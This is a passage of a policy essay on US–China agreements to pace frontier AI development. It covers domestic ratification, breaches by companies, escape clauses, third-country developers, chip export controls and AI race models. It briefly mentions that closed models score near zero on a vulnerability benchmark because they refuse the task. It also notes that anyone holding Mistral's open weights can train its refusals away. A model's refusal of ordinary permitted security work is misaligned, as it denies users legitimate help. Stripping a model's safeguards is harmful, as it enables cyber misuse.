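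Both governments can use the same tactic. Suppose each could bind itself to a limit 2 points stricter than its original one, which was 4 for A and 7 for B. If only A does this, the cap rises to 6.5. If only B does, it falls to 4.5. If both do, A accepts nothing below 6 and B nothing above 5, so the talks fail even though 5.5 was within both governments' original limits.

A negotiator also has to convince the other side that the deal will be approved at home. In 1978, Carter persuaded Schmidt that lifting oil price controls was politically impossible immediately but possible by 1981. A government that doubts its partner can deliver will ask for more in compensation, and Putnam points out that it may pretend to doubt this to get a better offer.

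Divisions at home can make a deal easier as well as harder. Putnam imagines two possible agreements, X and Y. Forty-five percent of voters would accept only X, 45 percent only Y, and 10 percent either. Both agreements would then win 55 percent against no deal, so the negotiator can bring home whichever one the foreigners prefer. If 90 percent would accept only X, the negotiator can bring home only X. American AI companies disagree about pacing, which might give an American president more room to negotiate than a united industry would.

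### Breaches that no government intended

Most theories of repeated games assume that a player who breaks a bargain does so deliberately. Putnam distinguishes this from involuntary defection, in which a government intends to keep a bargain but cannot make its domestic actors comply. During trade talks in the 1960s, American negotiators agreed to abolish a customs rule called the American Selling Price, but Congress refused to ratify the change. A few years later, the Japanese prime minister, Eisaku Sato, could not keep a promise on textiles that he had made to President Richard Nixon.

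Putnam uses "ratification" to mean any domestic decision needed to endorse or carry out a deal. If unions refuse to cooperate with spending cuts their government promised the International Monetary Fund, ratification has failed, even if the legislature approved the deal. By the same reasoning, an AI company can undo ratification by exceeding a cap years after a treaty has taken effect.

The risk grows with the number of companies. Suppose each has a 5 percent chance of breaching the cap in any year, independently of the others, and foreigners judge a country by its worst company. The country then complies fully in 95 percent of years if it has one company, about 77 percent if it has five and about 60 percent if it has ten. If companies tended to breach in the same years, there would be more years without a breach, but more companies would breach, on average, in the years that had one.

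Tit-for-tat between two countries with five companies each soon breaks down, even though neither government chooses to cheat first. In the first year, there is a 40 percent chance of a breach on at least one side. If only one side breaches, the two governments take turns retaliating, and each year there is a 23 percent chance that the country whose turn it is to cooperate will breach by accident. Both have then defected, and under tit-for-tat they go on defecting forever. On average, they reach that point in a little over six years.

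A milder rule would suspend the agreement for a fixed number of years after any breach and then resume it. The next table uses the payoffs from the original prisoner's dilemma (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the other if only one defects). A breach by any company counts as its country's defection for that year. The discount factor is 0.9, and each government can see that a breach occurred but not whether the other government intended it.

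| Companies in each country | Chance that one country complies fully in a year | Shortest suspension that deters cheating | Share of years the agreement is in force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 2 years | 84% |
| 5 | 77% | 4 years | 38% |
| 10 | 60% | None is long enough | – |

With ten companies in each country, even a permanent suspension fails to deter cheating, however patient the governments are. Only 36 percent of years would pass without a breach on either side. A government can therefore expect punishment in almost two years out of three even if it is honest, so it has little to lose by cheating.

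### What tolerance costs

A government could deliberately overlook a small number of breaches by its own companies. If each country has ten companies, for example, a government could let one ignore the cap while trying to control the other nine. The more breaches the rule allows, the easier this becomes.

| Breaches tolerated in a year | Chance of punishing an honest government | Chance of punishing a government that lets one company cheat |
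|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 100% |
| One | 9% | 37% |
| Two | 1% | 7% |

Tolerating one breach spares honest governments most of the punishment they don't deserve, but it also lets a cheating government escape punishment in nearly two years out of three. This matters more in AI than in most industries, because a government may need only one frontier company to win a race. A better rule might depend on the size of the breach. Governments could forgive a company that miscounted its computing power by a few percent and still respond to one that trained a model at twice the limit.

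Shorter punishments are another form of tolerance. In *Optimal Imperfection?*, Downs and Rocke studied agreements whose members sometimes face strong domestic pressure to cheat. They explained the weak enforcement of world trade rules partly as a way to cope with domestic industries' occasional demands for protection. Governments that expect such pressure prefer shorter punishments, but these can sustain only less ambitious cooperation.

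An escape clause lets a country temporarily suspend a commitment without violating the agreement. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, ask when countries would want one. In their model, two governments play a repeated prisoner's dilemma in which the domestic pressure to defect changes unpredictably from round to round. A government can cooperate, defect, or use the escape clause and accept a penalty. If it accepts the penalty, the other government does not retaliate, partly because it may need the clause itself later.

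The penalty for using the clause must be neither too low nor too high. Suppose the future of an agreement is worth 9 to a government. In an ordinary year it could gain 2 by breaking the rules, but in a bad year, perhaps when its companies are about to fall far behind, it could gain 12. Without the clause, it would keep the agreement in ordinary years and abandon it in the first bad one. With a penalty of 4, it would use the clause only in bad years, gaining 8 each time and keeping the agreement. With a penalty of 1, it would use the clause every year, and with a penalty of 10, it would abandon the agreement in the first bad year.

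American trade cases give some idea of how much it matters whether a country owes compensation for protecting an industry. Rosendorff and Milner report that industries brought 92 cases under the main American escape clause between 1975 and 1990, or about six a year. Industries can also seek protection by complaining that foreigners are selling goods at unfairly low prices, in which case the importing country owes no compensation. American industries filed 77 of these complaints between 1994 and 1999, or about thirteen a year.

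An escape clause can also make an agreement easier to reach. When a deal will last longer, each side has more reason to hold out for better terms at the start. If both know they can get temporary relief later, the original terms matter less.

With a low enough penalty, cooperation in this model can survive even among governments that care little about the future. But Rosendorff and Milner count a year in which a country pays the penalty to escape as a year of cooperation, which makes the result less impressive. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, questioned whether high compliance shows that an agreement is working well. In the earlier example, companies would almost always comply with a cap of 9.5, because it would hardly slow them down.

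Applying escape clauses to AI raises two further difficulties. First, a company that uses a one-year exemption to train a much more capable model still has the model when the year ends, whereas trade can largely return to what it was before once a country lifts a temporary tariff. Rosendorff and Milner note that the SALT agreements, which limited American and Soviet nuclear weapons, had no escape clause of this kind. Second, a government might exaggerate the political pressure it faces. *Enforcement, Private Political Pressure and the GATT/WTO Escape Clause* (Bagwell and Staiger, 2004) studies trade agreements in which each government has private information about that pressure.

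One feature of these clauses might still suit an AI agreement. The country that uses the clause penalizes itself in public, and an international body only has to confirm that it did so. A government whose company exceeded a compute cap could likewise report the breach, make the company stop using the resulting model and accept a lower cap the next year. The other government would then judge it by its response and retaliate only if it did nothing. This would help only with breaches that somebody discovers.

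### Fewer players abroad, more control at home

When governments do the bargaining, only two parties negotiate internationally, however many companies each country has. The number of companies still matters, because each government has to control its own. To comply fully in 95 percent of years, a country with one company can accept a 5 percent annual risk of a breach, but a country with ten has to reduce the annual risk at each company to about 0.5 percent.

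Axelrod and Keohane (1985) called linked contests of this kind multilevel games and argued that they could help or hinder cooperation. *Institutional Structure and the Logic of Ongoing Collective Action* (Bendor and Mookherjee, 1987) analyzes a repeated prisoner's dilemma with many players. In this model, reciprocity works well if everyone can see exactly how individual choices affect the group's results, but its value falls quickly once monitoring becomes uncertain. Rewards and punishments from a central authority then become relatively more useful.

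Bendor and Mookherjee prefer to combine reciprocity with central control. Members practice reciprocity within small subunits, and a central authority rewards and punishes each member individually. This federated structure is more stable than reciprocity alone and often secures more cooperation than central control alone.

A two-level AI agreement would resemble this only in part. Within each country, the government could reward and punish companies, and the companies could watch one another. The two governments would have no central authority above them, so they would have to rely on reciprocity. That is reasonable with only two parties, but each government can see the other's companies less clearly than its own, so the agreement would depend on reciprocity where monitoring is weakest.

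In *The Long-Run Advantages of Centralization for Collective Action*, Schwartz and Tomz (1997) found an error in the original mathematics that bears on domestic control. A central authority can detect and replace its least able members, so the group improves over time. Suppose four of a country's companies each have a 1 percent chance of a breach each year and the fifth has a 21 percent chance. The average is still 5 percent, and the country complies fully in about 76 percent of years. Replacing the fifth company with one as careful as the others would raise this to 95 percent.

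Bendor and Mookherjee (1997), in *Comparing Centralized and Decentralized Institutions*, accepted the correction but replied that it affected only the case of perfect monitoring, and that even there central control had no advantage over reciprocity. For AI, the bigger obstacle may be political. A government might revoke a careless company's license to train frontier models, but it would be reluctant to if that company were its best hope of keeping up with a rival.

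Retaliation also has to target groups that have influence and might change their position. Putnam advises governments to aim trade sanctions at uncommitted groups in the other country, because free-traders already agree with them and firm protectionists will not change their minds. He observes that retaliation in the trade wars between England and the Hanseatic League failed to deter because it was not aimed at the crucial members of the opposing coalition. If an American company broke a compute cap, Chinese restrictions on a supplier with influence in Congress might achieve more than restrictions on a company that already supported the cap.

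### Ratification in a one-party state

Putnam drew most of his examples from democracies, but he did not think ratification had to be democratic. In 1930, the Japanese military had a special role in approving the London Naval Treaty. In China, ratification might mean ministries, provincial officials and companies agreeing to carry out what the leadership had promised. Foreigners would find that process much harder to observe than a vote in the US Senate, where 34 of 100 senators can block a treaty.

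Putnam's theory predicts that a government with more independence from its domestic actors will have a larger win-set, so it can reach agreements more easily but can't claim as credibly that those actors would reject a bad deal. Schelling's tactic should therefore work better for Washington than for Beijing, while Beijing should have more reason than Washington to worry that the other side will fail to deliver. Rosendorff and Milner also suspect that democratic leaders need escape clauses more, because they are more likely to lose office after a sudden shock.

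Because Beijing has a reputation for control, many Americans would also assume that it had approved any breach of a cap by a Chinese company. If the government said it had failed to notice, that would sound like an excuse even if it were true. Putnam notes that a government may indeed present a deliberate breach as an involuntary one. In the United States, lawsuits, congressional hearings and press leaks would at least provide some evidence of what the government knew.

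Governments also tend to misread each other's domestic politics. The negotiators at Bonn usually did, even though most of them came from friendly democracies. Foreign pressure, which helped minorities at Bonn, can also cause a backlash, especially when it comes from an adversary. If Beijing publicly endorsed a compute cap, the cap's American opponents could use the endorsement against it.

A leader may also refuse a deal that domestic actors would accept. Putnam estimates that perhaps 80 percent of the American public and Senate in 1919 would have supported the Treaty of Versailles with reservations that Britain and France were willing to accept. President Woodrow Wilson rejected the reservations, and the treaty failed. Trump's opposition to strong AI regulation could block an agreement in the same way, even if Congress and most companies would accept one.

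### Companies at more than one table

Two-level bargaining is simplest when each company deals only with its own government. Putnam acknowledges that multinational companies can take part in domestic bargaining in more than one country. In negotiations over mining rights in poorer countries, for example, a company may advise both its home government and the government that owns the minerals. A chipmaker with customers in both the United States and China could lobby in both capitals against a limit on computing power, which would narrow both governments' win-sets.

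Companies can also help governments agree. If American and Chinese developers shared their methods for testing dangerous models, each could tell its own government that a proposed limit was workable. Putnam largely leaves direct contact between domestic actors in different countries out of his theory, and says this omission is more misleading when an issue attracts little public attention and the governments negotiate often.

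A company that dislikes its government's bargain may also be able to train a model in a country outside the agreement, or sell its technology to a developer there. Its home government might forbid this, but to enforce the ban it would need to know about the violation and might need the other country's help.

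## The case for bringing third countries in

If Washington and Beijing both slowed their AI companies, developers in other countries would face weaker competition for customers and engineers and have more time to catch up. People who want a wider agreement fear that one of these developers would eventually restart the AI race.

Extending Roussel and colleagues' formula to a third state suggests how strongly a pause by the leaders could tempt that state to race. Suppose two equally matched leaders face a third state that has a 2.4 percent chance of winning if all three make the same choice. If both leaders race, the third state raises its chance from 0.6 to 2.4 percent by racing too. If both pause, it raises its chance from 2.4 to 10 percent by racing, a gain about four times as large.

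Something similar already happens on a small scale when American models refuse a task. One cybersecurity test asks a model to reproduce a real software vulnerability and then patch it. The French company Mistral reports that its Large 4 model scores 82 percent, more than any other model. Several leading closed models score near zero because they refuse the task (Maier 2026, *Le Chonk on the Scales*). Mistral is also courting businesses that worry about losing access to closed models (Nolan 2026, *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*).

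### Who else trains large models

Mistral released Large 4's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) in October 2026, so anyone can download and run it. Downing (2026), in *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests*, reports that independent tests rank it the best model from outside the United States and China. The table shows how far behind it still is on the Intelligence Index, a combined measure of coding, science, office work and general knowledge. Large 4's score comes from Maier, and the others come from the index's publisher, Artificial Analysis (2026).

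| Model | Country | Score, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | United States | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | United States | 57 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | China | 46 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 | China | 32 |
| Mistral Large 4 | France | 26 |

Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding, citing a score of 19.7 percent on one test against 19.3 for DeepSeek's model. That 0.4-point lead means little, because Artificial Analysis ran the same test with its own setup and gave DeepSeek's model 28 percent.

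In June 2025, South Korea's government launched a competition to build a national model that performs at least 95 percent as well as the world's best (Nam (2026), in *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). Motif Technologies had the highest benchmark score of the entrants, 47 on an older version of the Intelligence Index, but the government eliminated it because it came last once the judges added their other criteria (Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*).

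South Korea now plans a separate frontier project worth 4.7 trillion won, or $3.5 billion. It aims to compete with the leading Chinese open models, and most of the money would buy 10,000 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips (Nam (2026), in *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year*). The work should begin in March 2027 (Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). Even if the project succeeds, South Korea's models would still trail the best American ones, unless the Americans had stopped developing theirs in the meantime.

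Developers elsewhere have mostly run smaller projects or adapted other people's models. In Abu Dhabi, the university MBZUAI and the company G42 built K2 Think (2025) on an Alibaba model. Canada's Cohere designed Command A (2025) to run on only two chips. India's government chose the startup Sarvam AI to train a national model and gave it access to about 4,000 Nvidia chips. In Japan, SoftBank and Preferred Networks train models mainly for Japanese users.

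These developers depend heavily on American chips. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia chips. In November 2025 the US government allowed G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to buy up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips each, and it could refuse the next order. *The Other AI Race* (Lu and Winter-Levy, 2025) describes the United States as the only country able to export such chips in large quantities. China cannot yet replace it as a supplier. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

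Epoch AI also estimates that 72 percent of the AI computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China. The remaining 18 percent or so is more than China's share, but it is split among many countries. Little of it seems to go into training frontier models. Poleg's *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated* finds that the United States and China account for nearly all the estimated computing power behind the frontier models in Epoch AI's database.

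### Could they catch up during a pause?

A third-country developer can start from the best open-weight model anyone has released instead of its own best model. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed the closed frontier by an average of four months since January 2026. Chinese models of all kinds have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months (Epoch AI).

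The lag may be longer than four months. When Artificial Analysis moved to harder and mostly private tests in October, the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model grew from 3 points to 12. That model's developer had not yet released its weights, and the best models available to download were 26 points behind the leader.

Developers need their own computing power to get beyond the models they can download. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that better methods halve the computing power required for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of the leaders' computing power could match the leaders about 27 months after they paused. It would take less time if the developer bought more chips, and more if the pause slowed the discovery of new methods, many of which come from the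 leaders.

| During the pause | Time to catch up with a tenth of the leaders' computing power | Time to catch up with a fiftieth |
|---|---|---|
| Methods improve as before, and the developer doubles its chips every year | 16 months | 27 months |
| Methods improve half as fast, and the developer doubles its chips every year | 23 months | 39 months |
| Methods improve half as fast, and the developer gets no more chips | 53 months | 90 months |

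These figures are rough, since the eight-month estimate is uncertain and covers only models up to 2023. Still, they suggest that the two countries could pause for a year without anyone else's help. The "extra year or two" that Amodei wants for safety research would be near the limit, and a five-year pause would need either the other developers' consent or control over their chips.

Training on another model's outputs is a cheaper way to catch up. In *s1* (2025), Muennighoff and colleagues trained an Alibaba model on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning from a Google model. The training took 26 minutes on 16 chips, and the resulting model beat OpenAI's o1-preview at competition mathematics. However, *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande et al., 2023) found that models trained to imitate ChatGPT picked up its style but little of its factual accuracy.

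Copying also depends on having a better model to copy, and during a pause the leaders would release nothing much better than they already had. A third country could therefore use this method to reach the paused frontier more easily than to move past it.

### Free-riding from behind and overtaking

A third-country developer that overtook the leading states would defeat the purpose of a pause, but one that stays well behind them is only free-riding. The leading states can tolerate that, although their companies will complain about losing customers.

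Which of these happens depends on how fast the follower improves as well as how far behind it starts. In the earlier example, a third firm starts six months behind, safety advances at half of full speed, and the firm reaches the safety threshold in a year. If a chip shortage holds the firm to 70 percent of full speed, it takes two and a half years, and at 40 percent it never catches up. A pause can therefore work while third countries keep improving, as long as they improve no faster than safety research does.

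But some dangers do not require a frontier model. Mistral says Large 4 refuses 96.6 percent of malicious cyber requests. Maier notes that anyone who downloads the weights can train those refusals away, and that the company has already seen some misuse. An agreement to keep powerful hacking tools out of circulation would need Mistral's cooperation now, whereas a pause in frontier development could work without it for some time.

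### Trade bans against non-members

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, is the usual precedent for drawing in reluctant countries. Its members stopped trading ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators. A country outside the agreement could keep making the chemicals but would lose most of its customers.

Barrett's example of five countries shows how this changes the decision to join. Without a trade ban, a country's payoff is always 1 higher if it stays out. Suppose a ban lowers each outsider's payoff by 0.6 for every member that refuses to trade with it, and lowers each member's payoff by 0.6 for every outsider.

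| Countries already in | Stay out, no ban | Join, no ban | Stay out, with ban | Join, with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 4.8 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 9 | 8 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| 4 | 12 | 11 | 9.6 | 11 |

With only two members, the ban makes everyone poorer without drawing in others, but once there are three, a fourth country wants to join, and then a fifth. A trade ban therefore needs a large enough group behind it from the start. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after at least eleven countries, accounting for two-thirds of the world's consumption of the chemicals, had ratified it. The United States and China would be a strong founding pair for an AI agreement, since few countries could afford to lose access to both markets.

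Members also have to be willing to impose the ban. In the table, four members who ban trade with one outsider get 7.4 each, but they would get 8 if they kept trading with it. Barrett argues in his work on trade sanctions that a ban can still be worth the lost trade, because production tends to move to countries outside an agreement and a ban keeps that business at home. American companies under a cap would have the same reason to want a ban on AI services from countries without a cap. They would lobby for the ban, and their customers would pay higher prices.

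The protocol also gave poorer countries an extra ten years to comply, and from 1990 richer countries paid into a fund to cover the costs of switching to other chemicals. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and eventually every country did. But China and India took four or five years to join, which is a long time compared with the catch-up times above.

Trade bans would be harder to apply to AI than to the ozone-depleting chemicals covered by the Montreal Protocol. A customs officer can find those chemicals in a refrigerator. The protocol's members decided that it wasn't feasible to ban products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with solvents. Most goods that companies design with AI likewise don't contain it, and open weights cross borders without passing through customs.

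Breaches were also easier to trace under the Montreal Protocol than they would be under an AI agreement. When emissions of one banned chemical rose after 2012, scientists used air samples from South Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. Training runs don't leave a comparable trace in the air, though neighboring countries might notice unusual imports of chips.

### Two rivals that restrain their friends

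The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 relied more on pressure from the two superpowers. Coe and Vaynman argue in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015) that the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to stop other states from acquiring nuclear weapons, even though they competed in almost everything else. Each had influence over its own allies that the other lacked. The Soviet Union worried most about a West German bomb, which the United States could prevent.

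When South Korea tried to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium in the 1970s, the United States made clear that the purchase would put the alliance at risk, and South Korea gave it up. The United States could make this threat because it was paying for South Korea's defense, and it was willing to make it because a new nuclear power would have endangered the United States too. The superpowers' bargain to restrain their allies was also reciprocal, since either could have relaxed its pressure on its own allies if the other did.

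*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes a similar structure. A coalition led by the United States and China would restrict the scale of AI training and ban dangerous research. Members would verify compliance because they do not trust each other. People could keep using today's safe AI applications. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this does not yet exist.

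Both the United States and China could help restrain third countries, though American leverage is more obvious. France, South Korea, Japan and the Gulf states are American allies or partners, and all of them want American chips. But developers without much computing power also need a good model to start from, and the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. In a reciprocal deal, the United States could limit chip sales to countries that refuse to join, while China stops its companies from releasing the weights of more capable models. Each could see whether the other was doing its part, because chip exports appear in trade figures and released weights are public.

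The United States and China would both lose business and influence if they gave up competing to supply AI to third countries. Lu and Winter-Levy want the United States to promote its AI exports in countries such as Brazil, India and Indonesia because cheap Chinese models might otherwise become the default there. DeepSeek's app was the most downloaded in 140 markets soon after its release. Either side might also suspect the other of using the agreement to win those markets.

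### Certifying countries instead of companies

In *International Governance of Civilian AI*, Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) set out a way to include many countries without an international inspector in every company. States would create an International AI Organization and agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI. The organization would certify countries whose laws and regulators met the standards, and each country would license and inspect its own developers.

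Certified countries would refuse to import goods whose supply chains involve AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to export specialized chips to those countries. Trager and colleagues suggest making both bans a condition of certification, so a country that kept selling chips to an uncertified one would risk losing its own certification. This addresses a problem that Axelrod and Keohane identified, which is that each player would rather leave punishment to someone else.

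National regulators would bear most of the costs, and companies would have to reveal their secrets only to their own governments. An honest company in a badly run country would suffer along with the other companies there, which would give it a strong reason to demand better regulation.

The proposal borrows from existing bodies that oversee aviation, shipping and money laundering. The Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards against money laundering, keeps public lists of countries that fall short, and banks become wary of doing business there. This has pushed many small countries to change their laws, but large ones are harder to punish. The task force suspended Russia's membership in 2023 but didn't blacklist the country. An AI organization would face a worse version of this problem, because the countries most able to cause a catastrophe are also the ones whose markets and chips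 everyone else needs. Certification looks better suited to enforcing a US–China agreement on France or the Emirates than on the United States or China.

### The countries that make chipmaking machines

Some third countries matter more as suppliers than as developers. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and Japanese companies supply other essential equipment and materials. Unlike most members of a large group, each of these countries is close to indispensable. If the Netherlands refused to cooperate, the others could not easily make up for its absence, so it cannot assume that somebody else will do its part.

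The United States has already used this position against China. Its export controls of October 2022 applied to foreign companies as well as American ones, and The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025) describes Japan and the Netherlands as dragged in unwillingly. Both have continued to resist parts of the rules. The essay puts the cost to companies such as ASML, Nvidia, Samsung and SK Hynix in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so companies in allied countries bore much of the cost of a punishment that Washington chose.

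An agreement that included China would also need these suppliers, but to stop outsiders from building up enough computing power to overtake. The suppliers might be more willing to help if they could keep selling to both of the largest markets. Another inducement is help with data centers, which Lu and Winter-Levy suggest giving to countries that commit to export controls and security standards, though they propose this for American strategy and not for a joint pause. They also note that a supplier can restrict access to cloud computing whenever it needs to, but not to chips it has already shipped.

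Smuggling limits what these controls can achieve. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. Mistral trained Large 4 on newer chips equivalent to perhaps 10,000 H100s, less than 2 percent of that number. It would be difficult to stop a single developer from obtaining so few chips, but easier to stop it from obtaining enough to pass the leaders.

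Some countries matter mainly because chips pass through them. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. Malaysia has no frontier developer, but an agreement that ignored its customs service would leave a large gap in enforcement. With its chip rule of November 2026, which covers data centers abroad that serve Chinese companies, the US is trying to close such gaps without the other countries' consent.

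### Coalitions of middle powers

Other designs begin with third countries instead of Washington and Beijing. Babic and Wong argue that middle powers gain bargaining strength through unconventional alignments with one another. At Davos in January 2026, Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, made a broader appeal for middle powers to act together.

*How Middle Powers May Prevent the Development of Artificial Superintelligence* (Amadori, Alfour and colleagues, 2025) proposes an agreement that middle powers could start without either superpower. Members would give up superintelligence and put economic pressure on countries that pursued it. The pressure would grow as more countries joined, until the superpowers preferred to join.

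The middle powers could withhold supplies needed to make AI chips. The Netherlands and Japan provide chipmaking equipment, and South Korean companies make most of the fast memory the chips require. But if these countries cut off supplies as punishment, ASML and SK Hynix would lose their best customers, and the United States could retaliate with tariffs or by withdrawing military protection. Their governments would accept these consequences only if they feared superintelligence more than the United States, and each would want the others to act first.

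A coalition could also make the race worse. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), whose contributors include the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, proposes that middle powers pool their talent and computing power to build advanced AI. None of them is near the frontier, but together they have a large part of the 18 percent of computing power outside the United States and China. If they built a frontier project, the two leading countries would have a third player to negotiate with. That would make it harder to leave the middle powers out of an agreement, which may be part of the attraction, but it would also make a pause harder to keep.

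### Do more members mean weaker promises?

Critics of wide membership usually object that it dilutes an agreement, because the least willing country has to accept the terms. Suppose five countries want to cap the growth of computing power at 1, 2, 5, 8 and 9 respectively, on a scale where lower is stricter. If all five negotiate from the start and decide by majority vote, the cap will be 5.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, suggest letting countries in gradually, starting with those that want the most cooperation. Here the two strictest countries might begin with a cap of 2 and require the votes of four out of five members to change it. The other three could join later, but they couldn't loosen the cap alone. They might not join, though, so the founders would need trade bans or payments to bring them in.

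The members also don't all have to promise the same thing, and the promise that matters from each country is often modest. The Non-Proliferation Treaty gives nuclear and non-nuclear states different duties, and the Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries more time to comply. Under an AI agreement, the United States and China could accept a cap, France and South Korea could agree to stay below it, and Malaysia could inspect its exports. Sugaya and Wolitzky's argument implies that countries with no prospect of developing a frontier model would add little to the burden of monitoring.

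### A cartel of two

Countries excluded from an AI agreement may see it as an attempt by the leading states to protect their lead. India objected to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty on these grounds for decades and called it "nuclear apartheid." The treaty obliged the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament in good faith, but more than half a century later they still have their weapons. A third country asked to stay behind in AI for the sake of safety could reasonably doubt that the restriction would ever end.

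This suspicion affects what governments do. According to *Why South Korea is racing to build a sovereign AI model* (Park, 2026), fear of losing access to foreign models accelerated Seoul's push for its own. The Cairo Review essay warned in 2025 that companies would keep their most advanced capabilities secret, even from American allies. A pause that the two leaders agreed in private would confirm these fears. Other governments might respond by spending more on national models, so trying to keep the number of players at two could increase it.

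Defenders can reply that the leaders would be accepting a limit too, and would give up more than anyone else. The leaders could also guarantee other countries access to safe models, much as the nuclear treaty promised help with civilian reactors. But a guarantee depends on the government that gives it, and Seoul worries that a foreign government might change its mind. Handing over the weights of models that had passed safety tests would be more convincing, because nobody can take them back. For the same reason, the leaders would have to be very sure that the models were safe.

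### Several agreements instead of one

Research on climate policy suggests there may be alternatives to an agreement between two players or a single agreement among everyone. In *Regional versus Global Cooperation for Climate Control*, Asheim, Froyn and colleagues (2006) compared one global treaty with two regional ones in a repeated game. They required punishments to be renegotiation-proof, as Barrett did, and found that two agreements could sustain more cooperating countries than one and leave every country better off.

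The earlier example, in which each country can spend 1 to give every country 0.6, shows why. By Barrett's limit, one agreement can hold only two countries to full cooperation. If there are four countries, the two members get 0.2 each and the two outsiders get 1.2 each. If the outsiders form a pair of their own, all four countries cooperate and get 1.4 each. If one of them cheats, only its partner suspends cooperation, and the other pair continues to cooperate. The partner gets 0.6 from its own pair by punishing and 0.2 by forgiving, whatever the other pair does, so the threat to punish is credible. The threat is also enough to deter cheating if the discount factor is at least two-thirds.

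Barrett found that it doesn't help for only some of the countries to punish, since the rest would want to renegotiate. Separate agreements between pairs of countries avoid this problem because the pair outside a dispute has no say in it, even though that pair gets less while the punishment lasts and would prefer forgiveness. In practice, it might still interfere. If the United States suspended an agreement with France, China would almost certainly raise the risk to itself.

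For AI, the result applies best where each country's contribution adds a little to everyone's safety, as with reporting incidents or securing data centers. European, Asian and Gulf groups could each cooperate on such measures and punish their own members for breaking the agreement. The result applies poorly to a pause in frontier AI development. If one group suspended cooperation, its members might start racing again, and the other groups would share the danger even if they kept their own promises.

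## The case for staying ahead rather than reciprocating

Every company and government that joins an AI agreement could break it. Some people conclude that the United States should rely on a clear lead instead, because a lead does not depend on others keeping their promises. A country far enough ahead could be careful without losing first place. Others would reduce the number of serious competitors by denying rivals the chips they need or by merging projects.

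President Trump gave the simplest version of the argument after Amodei called for pacing in September 2026. He told reporters in Ireland that the United States was ahead of China in AI and "frankly I want to keep it that way" (Garekar, 2026, *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*). He allowed that guardrails were possible, but complained that "negative forces" were warning of dangers that would never arise (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*).

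In *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026), the commentator Elliot Leavy argues that a country can win by reaching superintelligence first or by supplying the open-weight model that everyone else builds on. He thinks Amodei's plan would harm America's chances of both.

Some supporters of a lead take AI's dangers more seriously. Buchanan and Collins, who both worked on AI in the Biden White House, argue in *The AI Grand Bargain* (2025) that an American lead would stop authoritarian states from using AI to reshape the global order. They accept that it would not prevent accidents or stop a malicious user from designing a deadly virus. Amodei wrote in November that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first."

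The reaction to his September proposal gave skeptics more reason to doubt that others would slow down. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China* that Chinese state media called the proposal an American containment strategy and European governments said that halting AI was not an option.

Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, told companies frightened by their own unreleased models to slow down if they wished, but to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission." This advice fits poorly with the view that coming second means losing, because on that view a company has good reason to ask what its rivals will do before it slows down.

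### How a race turns safety into speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the best-known model of a race to build the first AI. Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s. The team with the highest score wins the race, and its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

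A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e stands for enmity. A team does not care who wins when e is 0, and considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster when e is 1.

Suppose first that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount x raises its chance of winning by x/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth se, so the gain is xse/µ. The cost is that its own AI becomes more dangerous, but this matters only if the team wins, which has a probability of 1/n. The cost is therefore x/n. Gain and cost are equal when

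s = µ/(en),

or the team chooses complete safety if µ/(en) is more than 1.

An extra team makes each of the others less likely to win, and so less likely to suffer the consequences of its own carelessness, but does not change what they gain by cutting safety. When µ and e are both 1, the chance of disaster is 50 percent with two teams and 80 percent with five.

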